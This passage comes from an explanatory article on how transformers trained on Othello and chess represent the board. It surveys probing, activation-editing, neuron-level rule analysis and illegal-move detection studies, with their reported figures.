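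Reinforcement learning reduced the number of false statements about the board in the model's reasoning, although the reward depended only on its final answers. The researchers also calculated what share of the moves mentioned in each model's reasoning were legal before reinforcement learning. Models with a higher share tended to perform better at the end of training. This fits the idea that good play depends on getting the board right, but the correlation does not establish causation.

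Legality seems to be one of the harder parts of the game to learn from questions and answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on six types of question about a board. By the end, it predicted with near certainty 97% of the tokens in answers about which side had more material, 85% of those about whether a player was in check, and 25% of those about whether a move was legal, the lowest share of the six.

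Answers sometimes improved without better written reasoning. One version of the 7-billion-parameter model had first trained on positions paired with the single best move. Its moves improved during reinforcement learning but often had little to do with its written reasoning, so it must have used something in its activations that the reasoning did not express. Another version had trained on sequences of good moves, and its reasoning mostly agreed with its answers. A second language model judged the agreement and may have made errors.

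If a model's legality rate rises after such training, the model may have learned to apply the rules more accurately, or it may have learned to prefer moves that are legal in most positions. Asking it to list all of a piece's legal moves helps distinguish these explanations, because a preference for moves that are usually legal would not help it find all the others.

### Checking moves from outside

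A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a rule engine to check its moves. The engine can reject an illegal move and ask for another, or choose the most probable legal move if it has access to the model's probabilities. In the second case, the program never plays an illegal move, even if the model outputs random numbers.

Results from Pleiss and colleagues show how much a rule engine that catches illegal moves could improve a model's apparent playing strength. They measure how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse a move is than a chess engine's best move, and count an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. In familiar positions, GPT-4o lost an average of 175 centipawns per move with illegal moves included and 36 without them. Illegal moves made up 14.4% of its moves but more than four fifths of its total loss. If GPT-4o had replaced them with legal moves of its usual quality,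 its average loss would have fallen to about 36. That is probably optimistic, because a model is likely to play worse in positions it has misread.

Rejecting illegal moves would not change the model's weights, so its first answer in the next position would be just as likely to be illegal as before. Each rejection shows the model that one particular move is not allowed in the current position, and some systems give it more information. In LLM Chess, the error message after an illegal move contains the whole position in FEN. A model that had been using the symbol board then learns the castling rights for the first time, so its second attempt is easier than its first.

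When a system includes a verifier, its legality rate measures the model and the verifier together. To measure the model alone, researchers need to record its first answers, before any correction. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the model's weights, so it can improve first answers even when no verifier is present.

### Legal moves and a hidden internal board

Companies do not usually let outsiders inspect the activations of their largest models, so researchers have to judge from the answers whether such a model represents the board. How much they can conclude depends on the prompt. Legal play from FEN shows that the model can read a position and apply the rules to it, but it is not evidence that the model tracks the game, because the prompt gives the board at every move. Legal play from a bare list of moves requires more, because the board has to be updated with each move.

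A reasoning model may do that work in its text. A few hundred tokens are enough to write out all 64 squares, and GPT-5 used thousands on a single move. In some of the tasks in Wen and colleagues, a model has to write out the board explicitly, by applying up to 15 moves to a position and giving the result in FEN. GPT-5's score of 97% on the basic tasks implies that it got at least 87% of these questions right. It can therefore work out a changing board accurately, but it may do so by writing and rereading notes, without ever holding a complete copy of the board in its activations.

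Turning reasoning off makes the test more like those on networks trained from scratch, because the model has to go straight from the moves to an answer. But the training data is still unknown, and a legal answer in a common opening may be memorised, so the unusual and random boards provide better evidence.

The high error rates on those boards are evidence that the model lacks a reliable procedure for applying the rules when it answers immediately, but they do not show that it lacks a representation of the board. The model could misread the FEN, overlook a check in a position it represents correctly, or find a legal move but write it ambiguously. GPT-5 improved with reasoning, which shows that at least some of its failures came from how it used the information rather than from not knowing the rules.

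Dionisopoulos and colleagues found a mismatch between moves and reasoning, so asking a model to explain itself can't reliably replace examining its internals. Researchers can learn more by asking separately for the board and a move, then checking whether the move is legal on the board the model describes. Even if every move were legal on that board, the model might not use it to choose moves. Testing whether it does requires access to the activations, which researchers have for models with published weights, such as Qwen2.5, and for the small networks they train themselves.

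## Reading and editing the board inside the model

Researchers who have a network's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes while turning the moves into a prediction. For each move in a transcript, Othello-GPT has a list of 512 activations after each of its eight layers. Each layer adds to the list it receives, and a final step converts the last list into move probabilities. If the network represents the board, researchers should be able to recover the contents of the squares from one of these lists. If it also uses that representation, changing these activations should change its moves predictably.

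### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs a trained network on many transcripts and saves the activations after each move. A rule engine replays the same transcripts and gives the true contents of every square. The probe learns to predict those contents from the activations, while the network's weights stay fixed.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each square, it multiplies the activations x by a table of weights W, which has one row for each possible answer:

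p = softmax(Wx)

The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities for empty, black and white. Each row of W is a direction in the space of activations, and its score measures how far x points in that direction. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it does very little computation of its own. A two-layer probe first computes intermediate values and sets the negative ones to zero, so it can combine several facts.

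A probe can score quite well without finding anything the network has learned. In Li and colleagues' Othello data, a probe that always predicts "empty" is correct about 53% of the time. The activations of a network with random weights still contain information about the moves, so a powerful enough probe could recover the moves and compute the board from them. The researchers therefore trained the same probes on such a network for comparison. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers, as a percentage of squares.

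| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Expert games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random play | 20.4 | 1.7 |

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. On the untrained network, the two-layer probe gets about 16 squares wrong, so it cannot work out the board from scrambled moves by itself, and most of that computation must happen inside the trained network. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network does not represent the board in a simple linear form.

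Probe accuracy also depended on how long a square had kept its current contents. Two-layer probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had changed some time ago, and less accurate on those that had changed very recently or very long ago.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same random-play network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of labelling it black or white. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, higher than the 98.7% of their best two-layer probe for black and white.

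A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let s be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when

s × t = +1

A linear probe can add s and t but can't multiply them. If a disc stays black for ten moves, s changes sign at every turn, so a direction that indicates black on Black's turns indicates white on White's turns. A two-layer probe can multiply s and t, which is probably why Li and colleagues needed one. Their evidence for a board representation still holds, but the representation is simpler than they thought.

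The new labels, "mine" and "yours", also suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. The network therefore needs to learn the rule only once.

Nanda and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network is less convincing. Their linear probe was only 34% to 37% accurate on that network, well below the 53% for always answering "empty", so something other than missing information must have held the probe back. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, provide a better baseline. They trained their own Othello network and measured what share of the errors made by always guessing each square's most common contents a "mine and yours" probe removes. The linear probe removed 97.5% of those errors on the trained network, 57.7% on an untrained one, and 79.2% when given the list of moves itself. Much of an Othello board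 is therefore predictable from the moves without tracking the flips, and only the last fifth or so requires computation that the network learns in training.

### Present but perhaps unused

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it to choose moves, since it could be a by-product of some other calculation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes could read the board even in an Othello network with a single layer. According to Brodjian and colleagues, the same study found that changing the internal representation of the board in such shallow networks had little effect on their predictions.

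*From States to Dynamics* reads a different kind of information from Othello-GPT, namely whether a move in the transcript was legal. Linear probes on the activations after layer 5 could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds of violation apart. The authors also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next,

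d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖

where z(t) is the list of activations at move t. After adjusting for what is normal at each stage of a game, the detector compares the shifts before a move with those from that move onwards. Given one illegal and one legal move at random, it gives the illegal one the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore respond to a broken rule, but the authors leave open whether this response affects the network's later moves.

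To find out whether a network uses the board that a probe reads from it, researchers have to edit that board inside the network and see whether its moves change. Balogh and Jelasity's comparisons suggested that the probed board had little causal role in most of their chess networks, but they did not run this test.

### Changing one square

In an intervention, the researcher runs the network on an ordinary transcript and edits the activations so that the probe's output changes for one square. The transcript stays the same, and the network finishes its calculation from the edited activations. If the network uses the board that the probe reads, its predictions should now fit the edited board.

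In the opening from the first section, Black has played C4, leaving black discs on C4, D4, E4 and D5 and a white disc on E5. White may play C3, E3 or C5. If a researcher edits the activations to make E4 white, White's legal moves on the edited board are B4, C3, C5 and C6. E3 is now illegal because E4 no longer holds a black disc to outflank. White can now play B4 or C6 because either move outflanks the black discs between that square and E4.

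The rule engine supplies the ground truth for the edited board too, because it can list the legal moves from a board and the player to move, without a transcript. Li and colleagues apply their top-N error count to the edited board, so N is the number of legal moves there, which is 4 in the example. A network that followed the edit perfectly would have no errors. One that ignored it would still rank C3, E3 and C5 highest. If its fourth choice was illegal on both boards, it would have four errors, because its top four would include two illegal moves and omit two legal ones.

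Li and colleagues change the activations by gradient descent, the method normally used to train a network's weights. They calculate how a small change in each activation would affect the probe's error on the edited board B′, and then adjust the activations to reduce it:

x′ = x − α × ∂Loss(probe(x), B′)/∂x

The number α sets the size of each step. The researchers edit activations only at the latest move, first after layer 4 and then after every later layer. A single edit is often not enough, because later layers can restore the original board from unedited activations. Edits that start too early change layers where the board is not yet reliable, while starting too late leaves too few layers to compute new moves.

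The edit uses only the probe and the target board, not the new legal moves, so gradient descent cannot directly raise the probabilities of the right answers. If B4 and C6 become the top predictions, the network itself must have linked the change on E4 to those squares.

Li and colleagues ran 1,000 of these tests on positions they describe as reachable by legal play and another 1,000 on positions that no game can reach. The model averaged 0.12 errors per test on the first set and 0.06 on the second, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 when they scored its unedited predictions against the edited boards. These errors come in pairs, so a failed test has at least two. At least 94% of the tests in the first set and 97% in the second therefore had no errors.

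The board in the example is unreachable, because after Black's first move there are always four black discs and one white disc. Such boards are the more demanding test because they cannot have appeared in training, so the network has no stored response to the whole position and has to derive the legal moves from the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats these results as strong evidence that the network uses its internal board. However, the individual lines of discs on an unreachable board may still be familiar, so the network could still rely on many small patterns.

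The two sets may also overlap more than Li and colleagues' description suggests. Brodjian and colleagues note that the original implementation allows a flipped board to be unreachable. In their tests on standard Othello, they searched exhaustively for a game that ended on each edited board. They found one for 441 of the 1,000 boards, proved that none existed for 555, and could not settle the other four. Edits worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards, which supports the original conclusion with more clearly separated sets.

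### Simpler edits and the limits of the board explanation

With the "mine and yours" labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board state inside the network by addition instead of gradient descent. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors. The success of such a simple edit is good evidence that the network's later layers get the board state from much the same directions as the probe.

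Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the random-play network, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the expert network, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it was predicting good moves.

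The method can miss squares that matter. If a move outflanks discs along two lines, breaking one line leaves the move legal, so editing a single square may have no effect even when the network uses that square correctly.

The board also explains only part of how Othello-GPT finds legal moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer where the probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the first where the top N moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves by then, so the network may have a shortcut that needs only part of the board. But board edits still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the board alongside any shortcut.

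### Probing and editing a chess board

Each square of a chess board is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player, which makes 13 possibilities. Karvonen trained linear probes on his chess networks, with separate sets for White's and Black's turns so that the labels were again "mine" and "yours". On games absent from the network's training data, the best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one. Probes on untrained networks classified about 75% correctly.

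Many squares on a chess board are empty, so a probe can have high overall accuracy even if it often misses the pieces. Karvonen therefore also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's predictions for a given piece that are correct with the share of the actual pieces it finds. For the opponent's queen, the score was 0.986 in both trained networks and about 0.57 in the untrained ones. The trained networks learned from human games, so a probe can read the board without the network having been trained on random play.

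To edit the board inside the network, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. He removed the same piece from the real board, sampled five moves from the network, and checked whether each was legal on the board with and without the piece. The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

| Network | Original board | Board without the piece |
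|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The rise from about 41% to more than 90% shows that the edit affects the network's moves, but this test is easier to pass than the one for Othello. Most of the unedited network's illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. An edit that only made the network less likely to choose that piece would remove those errors, even if the network did not represent the piece's square as empty.

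Comparison with the original board provides better evidence. The edited 16-layer network made legal moves 92.0% of the time on the board without the piece and 85.4% of the time on the original, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone. In such cases, including Karvonen's example of a queen moving onto the square of a deleted pawn, the network treated the square as empty.

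The edits had side effects. In one example, the probe became less certain about several other pawns. How well the edits worked depended on the layer. Editing a single layer of the smaller network gave at most 85.5% legal moves, and editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than no edit. Chawla and colleagues describe a similar limit in their Othello networks, where a change after the last layer can relabel the output but cannot redo the calculation behind it.

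Karvonen's networks also learned from human games how skilled the players were, which has no effect on which moves are legal. A probe could tell games between weaker players from games between stronger ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with about 69% on an untrained network. On boards that began with 20 random moves, adding a direction for high skill to the 16-layer network's activations raised its score against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%.

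### Choosing the direction and strength of an edit

An edit can fail because the researcher used the wrong direction or the wrong strength, so a failure doesn't prove that the network ignores the board. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each position and kept any that gave legal moves, the success rate rose to about 98%. That figure is an upper limit, since it relies on checking the answers before choosing the strength.

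Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the strength of edits to a chess network should fall exponentially as the game transcript gets longer, to keep the network's output valid. Using a single fixed strength could therefore make a network look less editable in long games than it is.

The choice of direction matters even more. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compares ordinary linear probes with probes that use a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a list of activations from a small number of directions, each of which researchers hope will correspond to one meaningful feature. Davis and colleagues scored edits by the probability the chess network gave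 to legal moves. Edits with ordinary linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, and those based on the autoencoder 41%. These percentages are not comparable with Karvonen's, which are based on sampled moves.

The autoencoder's result is compatible with *From States to Dynamics*, where one type of autoencoder improved the detection of illegal moves from about 68% to 75%. Detection requires only that legal and illegal moves look different, whereas an edit has to change the activations in a way that later layers can use.

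### One direction per square, or shared parts?

A linear probe for Othello has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents. The probe does not connect the direction for "C4 is mine" with those for "C5 is mine" or "C4 is empty". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether a probe built from shared parts could read the board as well.

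Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty". It converts the activations into a matrix B and calculates the score for contents c on square s as

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe uses the same three contents vectors for all 64 squares. It reached 99% accuracy with 52-dimensional square vectors and two-dimensional contents vectors. One of the two contents dimensions mainly separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "yours".

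To check the probe by intervention, the researchers replaced one pairing of square and contents in B and converted the change back into activations. They then compared all the moves to which the model gave more than 1% probability with the legal moves on the edited board. Errors were close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. Their probe has fewer parameters than the linear probe (56,582 versus 98,304), but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A third of the linear probe's parameters are redundant, because probabilities depend only on the differences between the three scores. Without those, the linear probe would have 65,536 parameters, and Lee's probe would be only about 14% smaller. Edits made with either probe work, so their success doesn't show which probe better describes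 how the network works.

The learned square vectors also form a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board are visible. Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the board's grid in probes on an untrained network, so some of this geometry may come from correlations between neighbouring squares in the games.

### Games that need less of a board

All the Othello edits above used networks trained on games where discs flip. Brodjian and colleagues asked whether the rules themselves affect how editable a network's board is. They kept the network design and the amount of training the same and changed only the game:

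- In adjacent-flip, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, including diagonally. Outflanked discs still flip, but this happens much less often, with 0.27 flips per move compared with 2.2 in standard Othello.
- In adjacent-noflip, players follow the same placement rule and discs never change colour.
- In standard-noflip, a move must outflank an opposing disc, as in ordinary Othello, but the outflanked discs keep their colour.

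Each network's predictions came close to the best possible for its game, so poor predictions cannot explain a failed edit. In each test, the researchers changed the colour of one disc after 20 moves, using only cases where this altered the legal moves. They compared three ways of editing. The first makes the smallest change that gives the linear probe the desired reading. The second uses gradient descent on a two-layer probe, as Li and colleagues did. The third trains a separate network, called an inverse map, to produce activations from a board, then replaces the activations at one layer with its output.

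The main score looks only at squares whose legality changes:

edit index = (distance from original board's moves − distance from edited board's moves) ÷ (sum of the two distances)

The score is +1 if the predictions match the edited board and −1 if they match the original. As before, the table also shows the share of a simple guesser's errors that the linear probe removes.

| Game | Probe on network | Probe on list of moves | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
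|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.5% | 79.2% | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent-flip | 94.7% | 88.8% | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent-noflip | 98.8% | 98.8% | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard-noflip | 100% | 100% | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Probes read the board almost perfectly in all four games, but edits based on them worked reliably only in standard Othello. Some intermediate scores, especially the inverse map's score for adjacent-noflip, varied a lot when the researchers retrained the networks, so the exact values of those scores mean little. The difference between standard Othello and the two games without flips is much larger than this variation.

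The result for standard-noflip is the easiest to explain, because without flips the placement rule always produces the same checkerboard, so a square's position determines the colour of any disc on it. Even a probe on an untrained network could read the colours perfectly. The trained network only has to track which squares are full and whose turn it is, and its training games contain no information about what would happen if a disc had the other colour.

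Brodjian and colleagues explain this with the idea of a causal state, the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible predictions. Two transcripts h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future moves | h) = P(future moves | h′)

This resembles the Myhill–Nerode idea that positions with the same legal continuations count as one state, but it also compares probabilities. The full board is always enough for the best predictions, but a smaller summary may do just as well. In standard-noflip, the smaller summary leaves out colour. The researchers suggest that more complicated rules leave fewer summaries that are good enough, which pushes a network towards representing the board itself.

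That explanation works less well for adjacent-noflip, where the colours do affect which moves are legal. The network needs the colours, but it may not need to combine them into a representation of the board. Each disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it, so attention can look up the original move whenever a colour matters. Consistent with this reading, the inverse map's edit index rose to +0.40 when the researchers applied the map at both the latest move and the move that had placed the disc.

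Other tests show that some of the failures came from the editing tool. In adjacent-noflip, an inverse map trained only on boards after 20 moves reached an edit index of +0.86, although it failed at steps where the other player was to move. The ordinary inverse map reached +0.88 in the same game when the researchers swapped the colours of two opposing discs in a way that left the board reachable. The network could therefore respond correctly to some altered boards, even though the probes gave no reliable way to produce them.

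In standard Othello, linear edits and the inverse map worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onwards. The researchers infer that the network compresses the transcript into a board in its middle layers and then computes the legal moves without using the transcript again. They tested only one network design at one depth, so a shallower network might not follow the same steps.

The researchers tested the idea of pressure towards a compact state more directly in a simulated world of two moving discs, where a network predicted what an observer would see next. Probe-based edits of the discs' positions failed in the basic version. In one variant, the network had to commit to its internal state before it learned the observer's next viewpoint, so the same state had to work for every viewpoint. The edit index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for linear edits and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient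 edits. The gain disappeared when the network could reread the whole history after learning the viewpoint. Othello-GPT can reread earlier moves at every layer, so nothing in its design forces it to build a board. The pressure to do so probably comes from how hard the flips are to follow.

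## How the model works out which moves are legal

Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changes its moves, which shows that the network uses that board but not how it gets from the board to the legal moves. A rule engine applies the same procedure to every empty square. It checks each of the eight directions and accepts the square if, in at least one of them, it finds one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. The network could have learned a general procedure like this, or many separate rules, each for one square and one line, that together give the same answers.

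### A rule for one square and one line

After Black opens with C4, White may play C3 because it traps the black disc on D4 against the white disc on E5. With "mine" for White's discs and "yours" for Black's, a rule for this case is:

if C3 is empty, D4 is yours and E5 is mine, then C3 is legal

The rule is correct whenever its three conditions hold, whatever is on the other 61 squares. It doesn't cover longer rows on the same diagonal. C3 is also legal if D4 and E5 are both yours and F6 is mine, but that takes a second rule. Two more rules cover the rows that end at G7 and H8. C3 has 17 such rules across all eight directions.

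The whole board has 1,036 of these patterns, but 76 belong to the four central squares, where nobody can ever play, which leaves 960. A network that stored all 960 and read the board correctly would identify every legal move, and no illegal ones, in every position. Near-perfect legality therefore cannot rule out that the network uses a collection of local rules. A collection with a few gaps could also score very well, because many moves are legal along more than one line, and top-1 legality requires the network to produce only one legal move per position.

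Othello-GPT also has enough storage. Besides attention, each of its eight layers has 2,048 neurons, for a total of about 16,000. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, applies a non-linear function, and adds the result to the activations along a fixed direction.

### A bag of heuristics

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a July 2024 post by Jennifer Lin (jylin04, 2024) and three colleagues, proposed that the network works this way. The post is an interim report, and its conclusion is a "best guess" that does not rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside the local rules. It numbers the layers 0 to 7, as do the later studies in this section.

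To find rules for legal moves, the researchers looked for neurons that become active when the board contains any of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Across 60,000 boards, they found 610 neurons that matched such a group with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. With a looser cutoff of 0.9 and all neurons included, coverage rose to 90.6%. If these percentages are out of all 1,036 patterns, 90.6% is equivalent to about 98% of the 960 that can occur in a game.

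The researchers then switched off pattern neurons to see whether they affect the predictions. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5% and barely changed the others. In layer 7, it raised the probability of the matching move by an average of 15%, so the neurons there suppress moves that earlier layers have promoted. The researchers suggest that this helps even out the probabilities, since training on random play rewards the model for giving every legal move the same probability.

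Local rules also seem to help build the board itself. Neuron 421 in layer 1 follows roughly this rule:

if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours"

Suppose B4 and C4 hold my discs, D4 holds my opponent's, and my opponent plays A4. The move outflanks B4 and C4, so B4, C4 and D4 are now all "yours" and the rule is right. But if B4 already belonged to my opponent, A4 outflanks nothing along this line, so my disc on C4 stays mine even though the neuron still pushes it towards "yours". In such cases the network takes longer to compute what the squares contain, but later layers usually correct the mistake.

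The rule uses whether B4 and C4 are occupied as a substitute for their colours. A network can easily work out from the list of moves which squares are occupied, but colours are much harder to track. The rule also doesn't apply to parallel lines elsewhere on the board. jylin04 and colleagues found that the probe's reading of a square often switches back and forth in layers 0 to 4, as it would if the network were adding up many rules that are usually but not always right. Some other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which also helps because corners, for example, are never legal in the first few moves.

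The design of a transformer makes such shortcuts useful. A person can update the board one move at a time, which takes up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that attention in a given layer can only use what the layers before it have computed for earlier moves. If the board for each move is complete only after layer 5, the network cannot start computing the next board from the complete previous one. It has to work from partial information, and a quick guess followed by corrections is one way to do that.

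The same limit makes it harder to tell a collection of rules from an algorithm. A rule engine also makes hundreds of small comparisons, but we call it one procedure because a few lines of code generate them all. The 960 patterns have a similarly short description, so neurons that match them could be one general rule written out in full. The A4 rule is different because it is only approximately true and applies to only one place. The case for heuristics is therefore stronger for how the network builds the board than for how it derives legal moves from the board. That case depends heavily on a few neurons that the researchers examined in detail.

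### Decision trees for single neurons

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates the search. Two of its five authors also worked on the 2024 post, so the studies are not fully independent. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree, which predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the position. The questions could be about the contents of a square, the latest move, or whether a disc had just flipped. Each prediction could use at most four questions.

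They measured the fit with R², which compares the tree with always guessing the neuron's average activity:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the tree) ÷ (squared error of the average)

In layer 5, R² was above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The trees fit about as well when given the board that probes read from the network instead of the true board, as expected if these neurons use the network's internal representation of the board.

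Because of the limit of four questions, some neurons that follow simple rules may have a poor fit. A line with one opposing disc involves three facts and a line with two involves four, but longer lines involve five or more, so only 532 of the 960 patterns can be stated in full with four facts.

A good fit shows only that a rule describes when a neuron is active. To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers took those with an R² above 0.7 and replaced their activity with their trees' predictions, one group of layers at a time. Legal-move accuracy stayed high, but when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activity, it fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

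A second experiment tested individual patterns. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees respond to one pattern, and compared positions containing only that pattern with control positions containing only the other. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block.

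| Measure | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Move fell below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Move fell below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Move fell below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| All R top-ranked moves legal, before | 99.995% | 99.998% |
| All R top-ranked moves legal, after | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The damage is greater for the matching pattern on every measure, so the neurons help to apply the rules that the trees describe. The abstract reports an effect five to ten times as strong, which roughly fits the rows for large drops, but the average fall in probability is only twice as large. In about two thirds of the matching cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the network must also promote it. The paper mentions one candidate, the "flip" circuits that Jim Maar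 found in 2025, which carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow simple rules.

The last two rows show that a legality score may barely reflect such damage. Illegal moves start with almost no probability, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above them. In one example, the raw score for D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05, while the illegal moves scored around 2.19. D1 became about 90 times less likely relative to a move with an unchanged score, but the position still counted as correct.

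### What an illegal move leaves in the activations

*From States to Dynamics* replaces one move in a legal game with an illegal one and probes the network's activations at that move after layer 5. Because the move is already in the transcript, the probes test whether the network registers an illegal move, not how it avoids making one.

A linear probe classified 89.0% of moves correctly as legal or illegal, on a set with equal numbers of each. A second probe, which also had to identify the kind of violation, was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four answers. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, although that rule requires the least knowledge of the board.

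The first probe had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.94. A detector gives each move a score and flags those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more illegal moves but also flags more legal ones by mistake. The curve plots the share of illegal moves caught against the share of legal moves flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

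Suppose two illegal moves score 0.9 and 0.4, and two legal moves score 0.6 and 0.1. The illegal move scores higher in three of the four illegal-legal pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The detector described in the previous section needs no labels. It compares each step length d(t) with the average μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) for that stage of a legal game:

g(t) = −(d(t) − μ(t)) ÷ σ(t)

The score of a move is then

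S(t) = √2 × (average g over the four steps from t onwards − average g over the four steps before t)

Because of the minus sign, shorter steps give higher scores. The detector's overall AUROC was about 0.68, or 0.75 with the best of eight sparse autoencoders. Without an autoencoder, the AUROC was 0.76 for moves to empty squares that outflank nothing, but 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. As a check, the researchers used their supervised probe to score legal replacement moves against other legal replacements and got an AUROC of 0.49, close to the expected 0.5.

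With an AUROC of 0.68, the detector performs well above chance but would make a poor alarm. At the threshold the researchers chose, it catches 65.8% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 31.7% of legal ones. In the games they sampled from Othello-GPT, roughly one move in 500 is illegal, counting only the first illegal move in each game. At that rate, only about one flagged move in 240 would be illegal.

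The researchers also warn that they have shown only a correlation between step length and illegal moves. Illegal moves never appeared in the training data, so shorter steps could be a general response to unfamiliar input and play no part in applying the rules. Testing for a causal link would require pushing the activations towards the pattern for a violation and checking whether the predictions change. Even a causal link would not settle whether the network uses one rule or many, since either could make illegal moves look different from legal ones.

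### Grouping boards by their legal moves

The rules the network uses may not depend on the whole board. In random-play games, two different boards with the same legal moves have the same correct prediction, so the loss on that move doesn't train the network to distinguish them. The difference matters for later moves, but the network can work out the new board from the transcript when it predicts those moves.

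Vafa and colleagues used their 2025 experiment with randomly labelled boards, described earlier, to test whether networks group boards in this way. They trained each network further on 100 labelled examples and repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

In randomly chosen games, two transcripts that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order. A network could then do well just by comparing lists of moves. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 openings of ten moves that were all reorderings of one another.

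The researchers divided the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones. The table shows how well each network distinguished the boards, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the network learned nothing useful. All the networks had first trained on Othello games. The RNN and LSTM are older designs that read one token at a time. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry forward a summary of what they have read.

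| Network | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

The lower scores in the first column suggest that the networks partly group boards by their legal next moves, but the grouping is far from exact. A network that grouped boards only by their legal moves would score close to 0 in the first column and close to 1 in the second.

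The grouping also explains very little of the transformer's low overall score. The transformer scored 0.624 across all pairs of different boards and 0.625 across pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must be very rare, about 1% or less. Most of the failures therefore involve boards whose legal moves differ. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, so a network that grouped boards by general resemblance could produce the same pattern.

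Other results in the paper support the view that the model tracks the board. The researchers trained the networks to report, after each move, which player had more discs. The legal moves alone do not determine the answer. The transformer first trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. Next-move training had therefore taught it something useful about disc colours beyond the set of legal moves.

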